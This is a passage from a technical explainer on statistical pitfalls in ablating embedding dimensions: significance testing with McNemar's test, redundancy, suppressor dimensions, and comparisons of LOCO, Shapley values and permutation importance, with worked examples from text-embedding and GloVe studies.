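A measured drop depends on which examples are in the held-out set. If zeroing a dimension changes b of n predictions from right to wrong and c from wrong to right, the drop is (b − c)/n. Its standard error, the typical size of the sampling error, is about √(b + c)/n. With n = 2,000, b = 9 and c = 5, the drop is 0.20 percentage points with a standard error of 0.19, so the data are compatible with no drop.

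This calculation accounts for both accuracies coming from the same examples. Most examples get the same decision with and without the dimension, so they add no noise to the difference. Treating the accuracies as results from two separate samples would give a standard error of about 0.95 points for a classifier with 90% accuracy, which is five times too large.

The standard significance test for paired results like these is McNemar's test (1947), which uses only the examples that flipped. Its null hypothesis is that flips in the two directions are equally likely, as *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (2018) explains. Under that hypothesis, b is distributed like the number of heads in b + c tosses of a fair coin. Fourteen tosses give a split at least as uneven as 9 to 5 about 42% of the time, so the p-value in the example is 0.42.

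When there are many flips, analysts usually compare (|b − c| − 1)²/(b + c) with a chi-squared distribution instead of computing the exact coin-toss probability. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026), which uses the test to compare detectors of AI-written text, switches to the exact version when there are fewer than 25 flips. Single-dimension ablation often produces fewer than that, so the exact version is the safer default.

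Real differences are also easy to miss with a small test set. In a worked example in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020), McNemar's test has about a 25% chance of detecting a real difference between two classifiers when the test set has 500 examples, and a nearly 80% chance when it has 2,000.

The drops in the even-spread model are far smaller. With 2,000 held-out examples, zeroing one of its dimensions would make about 5.2 correct decisions wrong on average and about 4.9 wrong decisions correct. The true drop is 0.015 percentage points, and the standard error is 0.16 points. It would take about 1.8 million examples to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop at the 5% significance level.

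The average margin is much more sensitive. In the same model, zeroing a dimension lowers it by 0.046, and the quantity being averaged has a standard deviation of 1 across examples, so about 3,700 examples would give an 80% chance of detecting the drop. When all the accuracy drops are tiny, an analyst should therefore check the fall in average margin before concluding that the classifier ignores a dimension.

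### Testing hundreds of dimensions at once

If none of an embedding's 1,024 dimensions matters, testing each at the 5% significance level should produce about 51 false positives. The exact version of McNemar's test produces fewer when flips are rare, because its false positive rate can't reach exactly 5%. With 14 flips, only a split of 12 to 2 or more lopsided counts as significant, which happens by chance 1.3% of the time, or for about 13 dimensions in 1,024.

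The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. *Signs of Struggle* (2025) used it for three McNemar tests between text classifiers, lowering the threshold from 0.05 to 0.0167. For 1,024 dimensions the threshold becomes 0.00005. To pass, a dimension needs at least 16 flips, even if all of them are from right to wrong, which is a drop of 0.8 points with 2,000 examples. The correction can confirm a few large drops, but no dimension in the even-spread model would pass.

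An analyst can also check the whole histogram by comparing its width with the typical standard error of a single drop. If the drops have a standard deviation of 0.17 points and each has a standard error of about 0.16, almost all the differences between dimensions are noise, so the ranking of dimensions is unreliable.

A split-half check tests the ranking more directly. The analyst randomly divides the held-out examples into two halves, computes every dimension's drop in each half, and correlates the two lists. The correlation estimates the share of the variation between dimensions in a half-sized sample that comes from real differences. If it is near zero, the order of the dimensions is mostly chance, but the classifier may still use them. In the even-spread model, for example, the correlation would be about zero because all the true drops are equal.

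Choosing the top dimensions on one half of the data and measuring their drops on the other also removes a bias in the largest drops. When the same data is used for both, the dimensions chosen tend to be those whose measurement errors happened to be large and positive. With 2,000 examples, the largest of the 768 measured drops in the even-spread model would typically be about half a point, more than 30 times its true value.

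Neither test accounts for the fact that a different training sample would give different weights and so different drops. An analyst measuring refit drops should therefore repeat the comparison with several training samples. This isn't necessary for fixed-weight drops, which concern only one fitted classifier.

### Many negative drops

Noise alone can make a large share of the drops negative. Every dimension helps in the even-spread model, but with 2,000 held-out examples, about 40% of the dimensions would have a negative measured drop, 13% a drop of exactly zero, and 47% a positive one.

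Some negative drops reflect real improvements in accuracy. A classifier trained on limited data fits some chance patterns, so it usually gives a nonzero weight even to a dimension with no information about the class. That dimension's contribution is random on new examples, so zeroing it makes the classifier slightly better. Zeroing a dimension can also improve accuracy by moving a badly placed threshold in the right direction.

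In both cases the problem is in the fitted classifier, not the embedding, because the best possible classifier could ignore the dimension. An analyst who suspects overfitting can retrain with more data or stronger regularisation and check whether the negative drops shrink.

### "Degrading" dimensions in text embeddings

Takeshita and colleagues made the most extensive use of one-at-a-time removal on text embeddings. They wanted to explain why the six encoders they tested performed almost as well after losing a random half of their dimensions. Across ten repetitions of the random removal, it mattered little which dimensions were removed. With half of them gone, the encoders kept 95.4% to 98.2% of their score on 12 classification tasks. On 14 retrieval tasks, which involve finding relevant documents, five encoders kept at least 94.6%. The sixth, Contriever, kept 87.3%, which makes it an exception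 to the paper's summary figure of less than 10% lost.

They then removed each dimension alone and averaged the scores over the 12 classification tasks, and separately over 13 retrieval tasks. They call a dimension *degrading* if the average score was higher without it.

| Encoder | Dimensions | Degrading in classification | Degrading in retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPNet | 768 | 246 (32%) | 595 (77%) |
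| Contriever | 768 | 398 (52%) | 498 (65%) |
| E5-large | 1,024 | 430 (42%) | 308 (30%) |
| E5-Mistral | 4,096 | 1,932 (47%) | 2,652 (65%) |
| Paraphrase-MiniLM | 384 | 182 (47%) | 117 (30%) |
| Sentence-T5 | 768 | 277 (36%) | 204 (27%) |

Their explanation is that random removal takes out helpful and harmful dimensions together, and the effects largely cancel.

The classification results are refit drops. *MTEB* (2022), which introduced the public benchmark the tasks come from, describes training a new logistic regression on whatever embeddings the user supplies, then scoring it on a test set. The retrieval tasks rank documents by cosine similarity and use no classifier.

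Takeshita and colleagues report no significance test for the single-dimension results, and the effects are very small. For E5-large in classification, all 1,024 scores lie between about 0.7140 and 0.7146, a range of 0.06 points, or six examples in 10,000. Removing half of the dimensions lowered E5-large's score by about 1.6 points, an average of 0.003 points per dimension. If every dimension helped by about that much, the true drops would be around a twentieth of the range in the plot, and modest noise would make it look as if removing many of the dimensions improved the score.

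The count of 430 fits this reading. If all the true drops were zero and the errors were independent, about 512 of the 1,024 dimensions would look degrading, give or take 16. The count is clearly lower, which suggests that the dimensions help on balance. At 42%, it is also close to the 40% that the even-spread model produces with no harmful dimensions, although that match is partly luck, because the percentage depends on the size of the test set.

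Removing only the degrading dimensions should give the strongest evidence that they really hurt performance. Takeshita and colleagues did this for retrieval. Sentence-T5 improved on its original score, and four other encoders improved at first and then declined. However, the researchers don't mention choosing the dimensions on separate data. If they chose and tested them on the same queries, some improvement would appear even if the choice reflected only noise. Contriever's score fell when they removed its degrading dimensions in bulk, even though each of the 498 had looked harmful alone. The score fell more slowly than when they removed the last dimensions in the list.

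They also counted the retrieval datasets on which each dimension degraded performance. No dimension in any encoder did so on all 13, but more than 20% of MPNet's dimensions did so on five, which they take as a sign that some dimensions are harmful across tasks. Chance would produce much the same pattern. If each dimension had an independent 40% chance of degrading performance on each dataset, 22% of dimensions would do so on exactly five, and almost none would do so on all 13.

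E5-Mistral is a more convincing case. In retrieval, 19 of its dimensions had negative drops at least three standard deviations from the average drop, compared with the five or six expected under a normal distribution. Twelve of the 19 were also among its 32 outlier dimensions, while the overlap expected by chance is less than one. These dimensions probably harm retrieval, since outliers can dominate cosine similarity. Unlike cosine similarity, a trained classifier could reduce their weights.

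### Redundancy as an alternative explanation

The even-spread model explains why single drops are tiny, but it overestimates the damage from removing half of the dimensions. The model loses 9% of its accuracy, while the six encoders lost only 2% to 5% of their classification score. The comparison is rough because several of the real tasks have more than two classes, but something else probably also limits the encoders' loss.

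Tsukagoshi and Sasano (2025), in *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings*, attribute the protection to redundancy. They kept only the first few dimensions of each embedding and trained a new classifier on them. Keeping random dimensions instead made no important difference. Two large encoders that take written instructions about the task, gte-Qwen2 and SFR-2, lost very little accuracy when their embeddings were cut to eight dimensions, from 3,584 and 4,096 respectively. With just two dimensions, gte-Qwen2 averaged 76.34 on five classification tasks, slightly higher than the 75.69 E5-large averaged with all 1,024.

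This result means that the dimensions of gte-Qwen2 must repeat much of the same class information. If the information were independent and spread evenly across all 3,584 dimensions, a classifier with 90% accuracy would score about 52% with eight dimensions left.

To measure redundancy without a classifier, Tsukagoshi and Sasano estimated the *intrinsic dimension* of each encoder's embeddings, which is roughly the number of coordinates needed to describe how the points are arranged. They embedded 10,000 Wikipedia passages and compared each point's distances to its two nearest neighbours. The intrinsic dimension was about 22 for gte-Qwen2 with classification instructions. For E5-large, which takes no instructions, it was about 42 or 38, depending on the prefix, and accuracy fell steadily as they removed dimensions. Redundancy therefore seems to explain the results for the instruction-following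 encoders better than those for E5-large.

Takeshita and colleagues considered redundancy and rejected it. They trained two encoders, saved copies at different stages, and compared the average correlation between dimensions with the share of performance each copy kept after losing half its dimensions. The relationship was positive for one encoder (0.45) and negative for the other (−0.30). But the share kept hardly varied between copies, ranging from about 98% to 102% for the first encoder, so there was little variation for redundancy to explain. Average correlation is also a poor measure of redundancy, because positive and negative correlations cancel, and a dimension can be predictable from a combination of many others while correlating only weakly with each.

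Later work also fits the redundancy account, at least for classification. In *When Is 0.1% Enough?* (2026), the classification scores of gte-Qwen2 barely changed down to 256 dimensions, while its retrieval scores were already worse at 1,024. In *To MRL or not to MRL*, Takeshita, Takeshita and colleagues (2026) compared ordinary encoders with encoders trained to tolerate truncation. The ordinary ones did as well or better until about 80% of the dimensions were removed, which suggests that this tolerance doesn't depend on special training.

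Part of an embedding can be surplus without harming accuracy. In *Your CLIP has 164 dimensions of noise*, Grzywaczewski, Płudowski and Biecek (2026) studied CLIP, a model that embeds images and text together. They removed the 164 directions along which the values varied least from one version's 768-dimensional embeddings. The share of images with the correct label among the model's top five guesses fell from 91.2% to 91.1%, compared with 89.3% after removing 164 random directions. The low-variance directions are weighted combinations of dimensions, though, so a histogram of single-dimension drops would not show them.

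Small contributions from many dimensions, redundancy and noise are enough to explain the classification results of Takeshita and colleagues. Some of the degrading dimensions may still really lower accuracy. This could be tested by choosing them on one set of examples, removing them, and measuring accuracy on another.

### Small average drops can hide large drops for single classes

*Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2018) gives evidence that a flat histogram of overall accuracy drops can hide large losses in single classes. A unit here is a pattern detector that a network applies across the whole image. The paper responds to an earlier finding that units active mainly for one class mattered no more to overall accuracy than other units.

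In AlexNet, an early image-recognition network, trained to sort photographs into 365 kinds of place, switching off a unit that responded to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 points for youth hostels and 15 points for bedrooms. Switching off a unit that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy for the waterfall class by 50 points. A 50-point fall in one class out of 365 lowers overall accuracy by only 0.14 points. More than half of the units in the network's last convolutional layer caused a drop of over 10 points in at least one class when switched off, but none lowered overall accuracy by as much as 1 point.

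Picking the worst of 365 classes for each unit can produce false alarms, because each class had only 200 test images. If switching off a unit flipped 10 decisions per class at random, the standard error for one class would be 1.6 points, and the largest of the 365 drops would typically be close to 5 points. The drops for youth hostels and waterfalls, equal to 46 and 100 images, are far too large to come from such random flips. When Zhou and colleagues removed random combinations of units as a control, the largest class drops were smaller, so the effect doesn't come only from choosing the worst class.

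The shape of the histogram also depends on how the network was trained. Dropout switches off random units during training, which spreads class information across the units. When Zhou and colleagues trained AlexNet with dropout in this layer, the largest class drop shrank for every unit. A flat histogram may therefore reflect the training method more than the task.

These units feed into further layers of a network, but averaging works the same way for a linear classifier. Plotting a separate histogram for each class requires enough examples of each class and multiplies the number of tests. With 768 dimensions and 20 classes, there are 15,360 accuracy drops to test, and about 768 of them would pass a 5% test by chance.

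## How do correlated dimensions distort the result?

The even-spread model assumed that the dimensions vary independently within each class. In real embeddings they are often correlated, so the value of one helps predict the value of another. Correlation can hide a dimension's importance, because accuracy stays up after the dimension is set to zero if another dimension carries the same information. It can also cause a large drop in accuracy when a dimension that carries no information about the class is set to zero.

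### A label stored twice

In the earlier example, the network stores the label twice, so that x = (y, y), and the classifier puts all its weight on dimension 1. Whether training produces such a classifier depends on the regularization penalty.

If two dimensions both equal y, the score is (w₁ + w₂)y + b, so the loss depends only on the sum of the two weights, and the penalty alone determines how that sum is split. Suppose the sum is 2. The L2 penalty is 1² + 1² = 2 for an even split and 2² + 0² = 4 if all the weight is on one dimension, so training produces the even split. The L1 penalty is 2 in both cases. Zou and Hastie (2005), in *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net*, proved that in linear regression an L2 penalty always gives two identical predictors equal weights, while an L1 penalty has no unique solution, and any split in which the weights don't have opposite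 signs is equally good. In practice, L1 tends to keep one of a group of highly correlated predictors, and which one is arbitrary.

| Regulariser | Weights | Fixed-weight drop, dimension 1 | Fixed-weight drop, dimension 2 | Refit drop, either dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| L1, everything on dimension 1 | (2, 0) | 50 points | 0 | 0 |
| L1, uneven split | (1.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

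All three classifiers make the same decision on every intact embedding, and zeroing both dimensions reduces all three to chance accuracy. But only one produces a histogram with a large drop. A tall isolated bar can therefore come from the regularization penalty instead of the embedding. With the L2 classifier, zeroing either dimension alone doesn't change accuracy, although it halves the average margin, from 2 to 1.

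An L2 penalty tends to give near-copies similar weights. For a regression with this penalty and standardised predictors, Zou and Hastie show that the difference between two weights of the same sign has an upper limit proportional to √(2(1 − ρ)), where ρ is the correlation between the predictors. Raising the correlation from 0.9 to 0.99 cuts this limit by about two thirds.

When other dimensions also contribute to the score, as they usually do, removing one copy of a duplicated dimension lowers accuracy slightly. Suppose dimensions 1 and 2 hold the same number, the label plus normally distributed noise with standard deviation 1. Dimension 3 holds the label plus separate noise of the same size. A classifier trained with a light L2 penalty has weights close to ½, ½ and 1, and is right 92.1% of the time.

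| Dimensions removed | Fixed-weight drop | Refit drop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 points | 0 |
| 2 | 1.1 points | 0 |
| 3 | 8.0 points | 8.0 points |
| 1 and 2 together | 8.0 points | 8.0 points |

Dimensions 1 and 2 hold the same number, which is exactly as informative as the number in dimension 3. But a histogram of the drops from ablating each dimension alone would make dimension 3 look seven times as important as either copy.

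### Suppressor dimensions

A suppressor dimension has no class information of its own, but it helps the classifier by cancelling noise in another dimension. Suppose that

x₁ = y + d and x₂ = d

where d is normally distributed noise with standard deviation 3, unrelated to the label. With weights 1 and −1, the score is x₁ − x₂ = y, and the classifier is right every time. Zeroing dimension 2 leaves a score of y + d, which has the correct sign with probability Φ(1/3), so accuracy falls from 100% to 63%. Yet no classifier could do better than chance with dimension 2 alone.

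Retraining without dimension 2 recovers no accuracy, because the best classifier on dimension 1 alone also scores 63%. The fixed-weight drop and the refit drop for dimension 2 are therefore both 37 points. The first correctly shows that this classifier depends on dimension 2, and the second correctly shows that any good linear classifier would need it. Neither drop shows that dimension 2 represents the class.

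The two dimensions have a correlation of 0.95, as high as that of many near-copies, but removing either one seriously harms the classifier's performance. A high correlation therefore doesn't show that the classifier can do without one of the pair.

In brain imaging, researchers often read a classifier's weights as a map of the brain regions involved in a task. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) uses an example to show why this is a mistake. One sensor might record a brain signal mixed with the heartbeat, and another only the heartbeat. The best classifier subtracts the second from the first, so it gives both sensors weights of the same size.

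The channel without the signal can even have the larger weight. In another of their examples, the class means are 1.5 and −1.5 in channel 1 and zero for both classes in channel 2, but the noise in the two channels is correlated. The best classifier gives channel 2 twice the weight of channel 1. Calculated from their figures, zeroing channel 2 lowers the classifier's accuracy from 99.0% to 93.1%.

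Haufe and colleagues distinguish a classifier's weights, which describe how to extract the signal, from its *activation pattern*, which describes where the signal appears. For a single score, the pattern is proportional to the covariance of each dimension with the score:

aⱼ ∝ Cov(xⱼ, s)

In the example with standard deviation 3, the score equals the label, so its covariance is 1 with dimension 1 and 0 with dimension 2. The pattern (1, 0) correctly identifies the dimension that holds the label, unlike the weights (1, −1). Computing the pattern takes one pass over the data, but the result depends on the classifier. If the score follows the label poorly, the pattern describes something other than the label. Comparing a dimension's average value in the two classes is a simple check that doesn't depend on the classifier. If the averages are equal but ablating the dimension causes a large drop,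 the dimension may be a suppressor.

Suppressors also complicate the search for shortcuts. Suppose the dimension with the largest drop follows text length. The classifier may be using length as a shortcut, or it may be subtracting the effect of length from another dimension, which would make the classifier less sensitive to length. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, similarly argue that a high importance score for a protected attribute such as gender doesn't establish that a model bases its predictions on that attribute. In their medical example, a disease depends on blood pressure but not on age. A good model still uses age to correct the reading, because normal blood pressure rises with age.

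They list more than ten popular methods that give suppressors non-zero importance, and argue that such methods are unreliable for diagnosing models or making scientific discoveries. Per-dimension ablation also gives suppressors non-zero importance. This is a flaw only if the analyst wants to know which dimensions carry class information. Neither kind of drop measures that.

### How correlation enters the arithmetic

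The effect of correlation has exact formulas in linear regression, which predicts a number instead of a class. Let w be a dimension's weight, σ its standard deviation, and R² the share of its variance that the other dimensions can predict. The last column assumes w²σ² = 1 and a correlation of 0.9 with one other dimension and zero with the rest.

| What the analyst does | Rise in mean squared error | Example |
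|---|---|---|
| Replaces the dimension with its mean, weights fixed | w²σ² | 1 |
| Shuffles its values among the examples, weights fixed | 2w²σ² | 2 |
| Removes it and refits | w²σ²(1 − R²) | 0.19 |

The dimension's contribution to the prediction has variance w²σ², and mean ablation removes that variation. Shuffling also adds the variation of a randomly chosen example, which doubles the error. After refitting, the other dimensions make up for the part of the missing values they can predict, so only the rest is lost. If another dimension has a correlation of 0.9 with the removed one, it can predict 0.9² = 81% of the variance, so 19% is lost.

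Refit importance shrinks further when a dimension is correlated with more of the others. If ten dimensions all have correlations of 0.9 with one another, only 11% remains. The shrinkage can be large even when each correlation is small. A dimension that is the sum of 100 independent dimensions with equal variances has a correlation of only 0.1 with each, but together they predict it perfectly, so its refit importance is zero.

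Statisticians call the last row of the table *leave-one-covariate-out* importance, or LOCO, and the shuffling test *permutation importance*. In *Mathematical Theory of Collinearity Effects on Machine Learning Variable Importance Measures*, Bladen, Cutler and Wisler (2025) say that permutation importance measures "predictive sensitivity" and LOCO measures "model necessity", and they don't argue that either is the better notion of importance. In their model, where all predictors are equally correlated, the square root of LOCO importance is proportional to the t-statistic that regression software prints beside each weight, which is the weight divided by its standard error. Their derivation relies on a conjectured formula for how the other weights change when a predictor is removed. The formula matched simulations with 3 to 12 predictors and 20 to 2,000 examples.

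The first two rows omit correlation only because they take the weights as given. Correlation can still affect the weights, as it did when the L2 penalty split the weight between two copies. The formulas are also for squared error, so they don't predict accuracy drops. For example, replacing one copy of the duplicated label with its mean raises squared error but changes no decisions.

### Shapley values

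Shapley values, a popular alternative, divide credit among correlated dimensions. Lloyd Shapley introduced them in 1953 to divide the winnings of a cooperative game. To apply them here, an analyst adds the dimensions to the classifier one at a time in a random order, retrains after each addition, and records how much adding dimension j raises accuracy. Dimension j's Shapley value is the average rise over all possible orders.

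Shapley values avoid assigning zero to both copies of the duplicated label, but they still assign a positive value to a suppressor. Whichever copy is added first raises accuracy by 50 points and the other adds nothing, so each gets 25. In the suppressor example, dimension 2 adds nothing if it is added first and 37 points if it is added second, so it gets 18.5 and dimension 1 gets 31.5. The values always add up to the total gain over chance.

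Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023), in *Feature Importance*, dispute the claim that Shapley values solve the problem of correlation. They ask how important X₁ is in a regression on d features, each with variance 1, where X₁ has coefficient β and all the others have coefficient γ.

| Coefficients | Features | LOCO for X₁ | Shapley value for X₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only X₁ matters (γ = 0) | Independent | β² | β² |
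| Only X₁ matters (γ = 0) | Identical | 0 | β²/d |
| Only the others matter (β = 0) | Independent | 0 | 0 |
| Only the others matter (β = 0) | Identical | 0 | γ²(d − 1)²/d |

(The paper prints γ²d² for the last entry. That can't be right, because it is more than the whole variance the features explain, γ²(d − 1)², which d identical features must share equally.)

LOCO and the Shapley value agree when the features are independent. When the features are identical and only X₁ has a non-zero coefficient, LOCO is zero and the Shapley value is close to zero if d is large, so both could lead a user to think the prediction doesn't depend on X₁. If X₁ instead has a coefficient of zero, its Shapley value can be large because it is a copy of features that matter.

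Verdinelli and Wasserman prefer a modified LOCO, which they divide by the part of the feature's variance that the other features cannot predict. In a linear regression, this cancels the effect of correlation and leaves β². They argue that Shapley values are hard to interpret and depend on how a feature performs in many submodels, most of which predict badly and are of no interest. Shapley values also take a lot of computation. With 768 dimensions, 2⁷⁶⁷ subsets leave out a given dimension, and even an estimate from random subsets can require thousands of refits.

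The modified version is undefined when a feature is an exact copy of another, because the calculation divides zero by zero. Verdinelli and Wasserman accept this because they think the data cannot determine the feature's importance in that case. But someone studying a linear classifier already has the weights and wants to know whether the other dimensions can replace the one being tested. The unmodified refit drop measures this, and the modification removes that information.

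### Shuffling and impossible inputs

Many warnings about correlated features concern permutation importance, and most of them don't apply to linear classifiers. In *Please Stop Permuting Features: An Explanation and Alternatives*, Hooker and Mentch (2019) simulated a quantity using ten variables. Variables 1 to 5 had a coefficient of 1, variable 6 had 0, and variables 7 to 10 had 0.5, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.5. The variables were all independent, except that variables 1 and 2 had a correlation of 0.9 in one version. They trained random forests (collections of decision trees), small neural networks and linear regressions on 2,000 examples, then ranked the variables by permutation importance.

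Without the correlation, all three kinds of model ranked the variables in the correct order. With it, the linear regressions still did, but the forests and neural networks ranked variables 1 and 2 above the three other variables that have the same coefficient, and often above variable 9, which has a larger one.

Hooker and Mentch attribute the distortion to extrapolation. If two variables rise and fall together, shuffling one of them creates combinations that never occurred in training, such as a high value of one with a low value of the other. A flexible model's output for such inputs is close to arbitrary, and the resulting errors count as importance. Even an irrelevant variable can gain importance this way. In a random forest example from the documentation of the R package *xplainfi* (2026), an irrelevant variable had an importance of 0.152 if it had a correlation of 0.8 with a relevant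 one, and 0.00002 if it was independent.

A linear model applies the same weights everywhere, including in regions with no data. Hooker and Mentch prove that permutation importance in a least-squares regression depends only on a variable's coefficient and variance, as in the table of formulas above. Ablating an embedding dimension produces combinations that never occur naturally, such as noise in dimension 1 of the suppressor example without the matching noise in dimension 2, but the classifier's scores for these inputs still follow exactly from its weights. The extrapolation warning is relevant if the embedding goes into a neural network instead, or if the classifier also takes products of dimensions as inputs.

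The distortion can be large when a model includes products of variables. In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) fitted a regression with products of pairs of variables to house prices in Boston. Shuffling the variable for residential zoning raised the mean squared error by about 220, although the variance of the prices was only 84. When they restricted the shuffling to realistic combinations, the increase fell to 0.72.

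Their restricted method first converts every variable to a normal distribution. It then predicts each variable from the others, shuffles only the prediction errors among the examples, and adds them back to the predictions. The conversion keeps the new values within the original range. They tested the method on Hooker and Mentch's ten variables. The correct importance of variables 1 and 2 under restricted shuffling is 0.1667 if they are independent and 0.0332 if their correlation is 0.9. Estimates from linear regressions and neural networks came close to these values, while those from random forests varied more.

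The fall from 0.1667 to 0.0332 leaves about a fifth of the original value, nearly the same as the 19% for refitting. The two are close because, as Hooker and Mentch prove, restricted shuffling in a linear regression gives twice the refit importance, apart from a small estimation error. Restricted shuffling therefore also measures whether a dimension is necessary, and redundancy affects it just as much as refitting. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) makes this objection, showing that in a linear model the importance of two correlated variables under restricted shuffling shrinks to zero as their correlation approaches 1. There is little reason to use restricted shuffling for a linear classifier, since it requires a model that predicts each dimension from all the others, and refitting the classifier is simpler.

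### Correlation clusters

A common remedy for redundancy is to cluster similar dimensions before testing them. *Permutation Importance with Multicollinear or Correlated Features*, an example in the documentation of the Python library scikit-learn, applies this to a random forest that classifies breast tumours with 97% accuracy. Shuffling any one feature lowered accuracy on the training data by at most 1.2 points, as if none mattered. The example then computes the correlation between every pair of features, ignoring its sign, and groups the features by hierarchical clustering, which repeatedly merges the most similar groups. It keeps one feature from each cluster. A new forest trained on these features also scored 97%.

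The result shows that the discarded features were redundant as a set. But the new forest is a different model, so its importance scores don't describe the original one. An analyst must also choose how similar two features have to be to share a cluster, a choice made by eye in the scikit-learn example.

Keeping one dimension per cluster can also sharply reduce accuracy. In the suppressor example, the correlation of 0.95 would put both dimensions in one cluster, and accuracy would fall to 63% or 50% depending on which one the analyst kept. Clustering by pairwise correlation can also miss a dimension that many others jointly predict, like the sum of 100 dimensions above. The retrained classifier's accuracy therefore needs checking. Finding a small set of dimensions that is enough for the task is a separate problem, discussed below.

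### Ablating groups

Clusters are more useful for choosing which dimensions to ablate together. Zeroing a whole cluster without changing the weights measures how much the original classifier depends on the dimensions in it as a group. In the example with weights ½, ½ and 1, zeroing the two copies together gives a drop of 8.0 points, the same as zeroing dimension 3, which correctly ranks the two sources of information equally.

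If the cut-off for a cluster is unclear, the group can be built one dimension at a time. Verdinelli and Wasserman suggest starting with one dimension, repeatedly adding the remaining dimension that correlates most strongly with the group, and computing the refit importance each time. In the same example, starting from dimension 1, the refit drop is 0 for that dimension alone, 8.0 points with its copy added, and 42.1 points with all three. A sudden rise means the group now includes the last substitute for the starting dimension.

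In large samples, adding dimensions to a group never lowers its refit importance, and removing every dimension reduces accuracy to chance. A large drop in accuracy is therefore unsurprising when the removed group is large. Comparing that drop with the drops for random groups of the same size shows whether the chosen dimensions matter more than randomly chosen ones.

### Ablating pairs

Testing every pair requires no clusters. The analyst compares the drop from zeroing two dimensions together with the sum of their separate drops.

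| Example | Sum of the two single drops | Drop for the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicated label, L2 classifier | 0 | 50 points |
| Signal and suppressor | 87 points | 50 points |

If ablating two dimensions together lowers accuracy by much more than the sum of their separate drops, this suggests that they can substitute for each other. A joint drop much smaller than the sum suggests that one is useful only together with the other. Small differences are weak evidence, because accuracy drops don't add up exactly even for independent dimensions. The average margin can't reveal either relationship, because its changes always add up.

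Hooker and Mentch consider removing pairs jointly and retraining the most reliable check they know of, and they point out that no set of single-variable scores contains the same information. Their formula for the fixed-weight case shows what is missing. Replacing two dimensions with their means removes from the score a quantity with variance

w₁²σ₁² + w₂²σ₂² + 2w₁w₂Cov(x₁, x₂)

Single ablations measure only the first two terms. For the duplicated label with weights of 1, the three terms add up to 1 + 1 + 2 = 4. For the suppressor example, they add up to 10 + 9 − 18 = 1, because the noise in the two dimensions cancels. An analyst can compute the third term for every pair from the covariances between the columns of the table of products. The largest values, positive or negative, indicate which pairs to test first. A large positive value doesn't prove redundancy, because any two dimensions that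 both follow the label will have one.

An embedding with 768 dimensions has 294,528 pairs of dimensions. With fixed weights and 5,000 examples, testing them all takes about 1.5 billion subtractions, which a laptop can do in seconds or minutes. At one second per run, retraining for every pair would take more than three days, or 97 days with 4,096 dimensions. Testing 294,528 pairs at the 5% level could also produce almost 15,000 false positives, so retraining makes sense only for the pairs that stand out with fixed weights.

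If three dimensions hold copies of the same information, an L2-regularized classifier divides the weight equally among them. Zeroing any one or two doesn't lower accuracy, because the remaining copies are enough to classify correctly. The dependence shows up only when all three are ablated together. With 768 dimensions there are about 75 million sets of three, and far more larger sets, so beyond pairs an analyst has to use the correlations to choose which groups to ablate instead of trying them all.

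## Does a dominant dimension stay important after retraining?

A dominant dimension often doesn't stay important after retraining. The duplicated label showed that a classifier can depend completely on a dimension that a retrained classifier wouldn't need. Something similar happened in two well-known cases with real embeddings, where researchers removed a dimension that dominated a trained classifier, trained a new classifier without it, and lost little or no accuracy.

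### Dimension 31 of GloVe

In 2016, Li and colleagues studied two sets of ready-made 50-dimensional word embeddings, word2vec and GloVe. They trained a small neural network on each of eight tasks. Three tasks involve labelling words in a sentence: finding the part of speech, recognising names, and dividing the sentence into phrases (chunking). In the other five, the network predicts a single word's prefix, suffix, sentiment, length in characters ("word shape") or frequency in Wikipedia.

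They then zeroed one dimension at a time in the trained network and measured the relative rise in log-loss. If L is the loss on an example and L₋d is the loss with dimension d set to zero, the importance of d is the average over examples of

(L₋d − L) / L

A value of 1 means the loss doubled. In the paper, the formula is printed with the subtraction reversed, which would give helpful dimensions negative scores and make scores above 1 impossible. The published scores follow the version above. When Li and colleagues applied the same formula to words in film reviews, "masterpiece" scored 104 in one model. They describe negative scores as cases where erasing a word improved the prediction.

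Dividing by L gives most weight to examples on which the network was already confident in the correct label. If the probability of that label falls from 99% to 90%, the score is about 9.5, although the decision stays the same. A fall from 50% to 25% may well change the decision but gives a score of only 1. A dimension can therefore dominate this measure even if removing it does not cause a large drop in accuracy.

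With word2vec, several dimensions stood out, and some tasks shared them. With GloVe, dimension 31 dominated almost every task. Li and colleagues removed it and retrained the networks, and dimension 26 became dominant instead. Only after they had removed both did importance spread over most of the other dimensions. The retrained networks did about as well as the originals on most tasks:

| Task | All 50 dimensions | Without 31 and 26 |
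|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 91.2% | 91.4% |
| Names | 95.4% | 95.9% |
| Chunking | 92.1% | 92.3% |
| Prefix | 33.4% | 33.9% |
| Suffix | 20.8% | 20.9% |
| Sentiment | 85.7% | 86.0% |
| Word shape | 25.6% | 25.0% |
| Frequency (squared error, lower is better) | 0.349 | 0.413 |

Li and colleagues' claim that performance did not drop is true of six tasks, but accuracy on word shape fell by 0.6 points (about 60 of the 10,126 test words), and the error in predicting frequency rose by 18%.

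The exception for frequency makes sense, because both dimensions are related to it. The size of a word's value on dimension 31 accounts for 55% of the variance in word frequency, and on dimension 26 for 27%. Li and colleagues suggest that the networks relied on these dimensions because frequency is useful for many tasks, but could get enough information from other dimensions after these were removed.

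The frequency task supports the second part of that explanation. Removing dimension 31 alone raised the error by only 2%, to 0.355. Even without both dimensions, GloVe predicted frequency much better than word2vec with all 50 of its dimensions (an error of 0.413 against 1.059). The other 48 GloVe dimensions must therefore hold a lot of information about frequency, spread out so that none of them stood out at first.

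In nearly every task, a histogram of the original fixed-weight results would have had one bar far to the right, for dimension 31. The results support only the conclusion that these particular networks depended on that dimension, not that GloVe keeps most of its linguistic information there. Nothing in the same histogram would have marked dimension 26 as the next dominant dimension.

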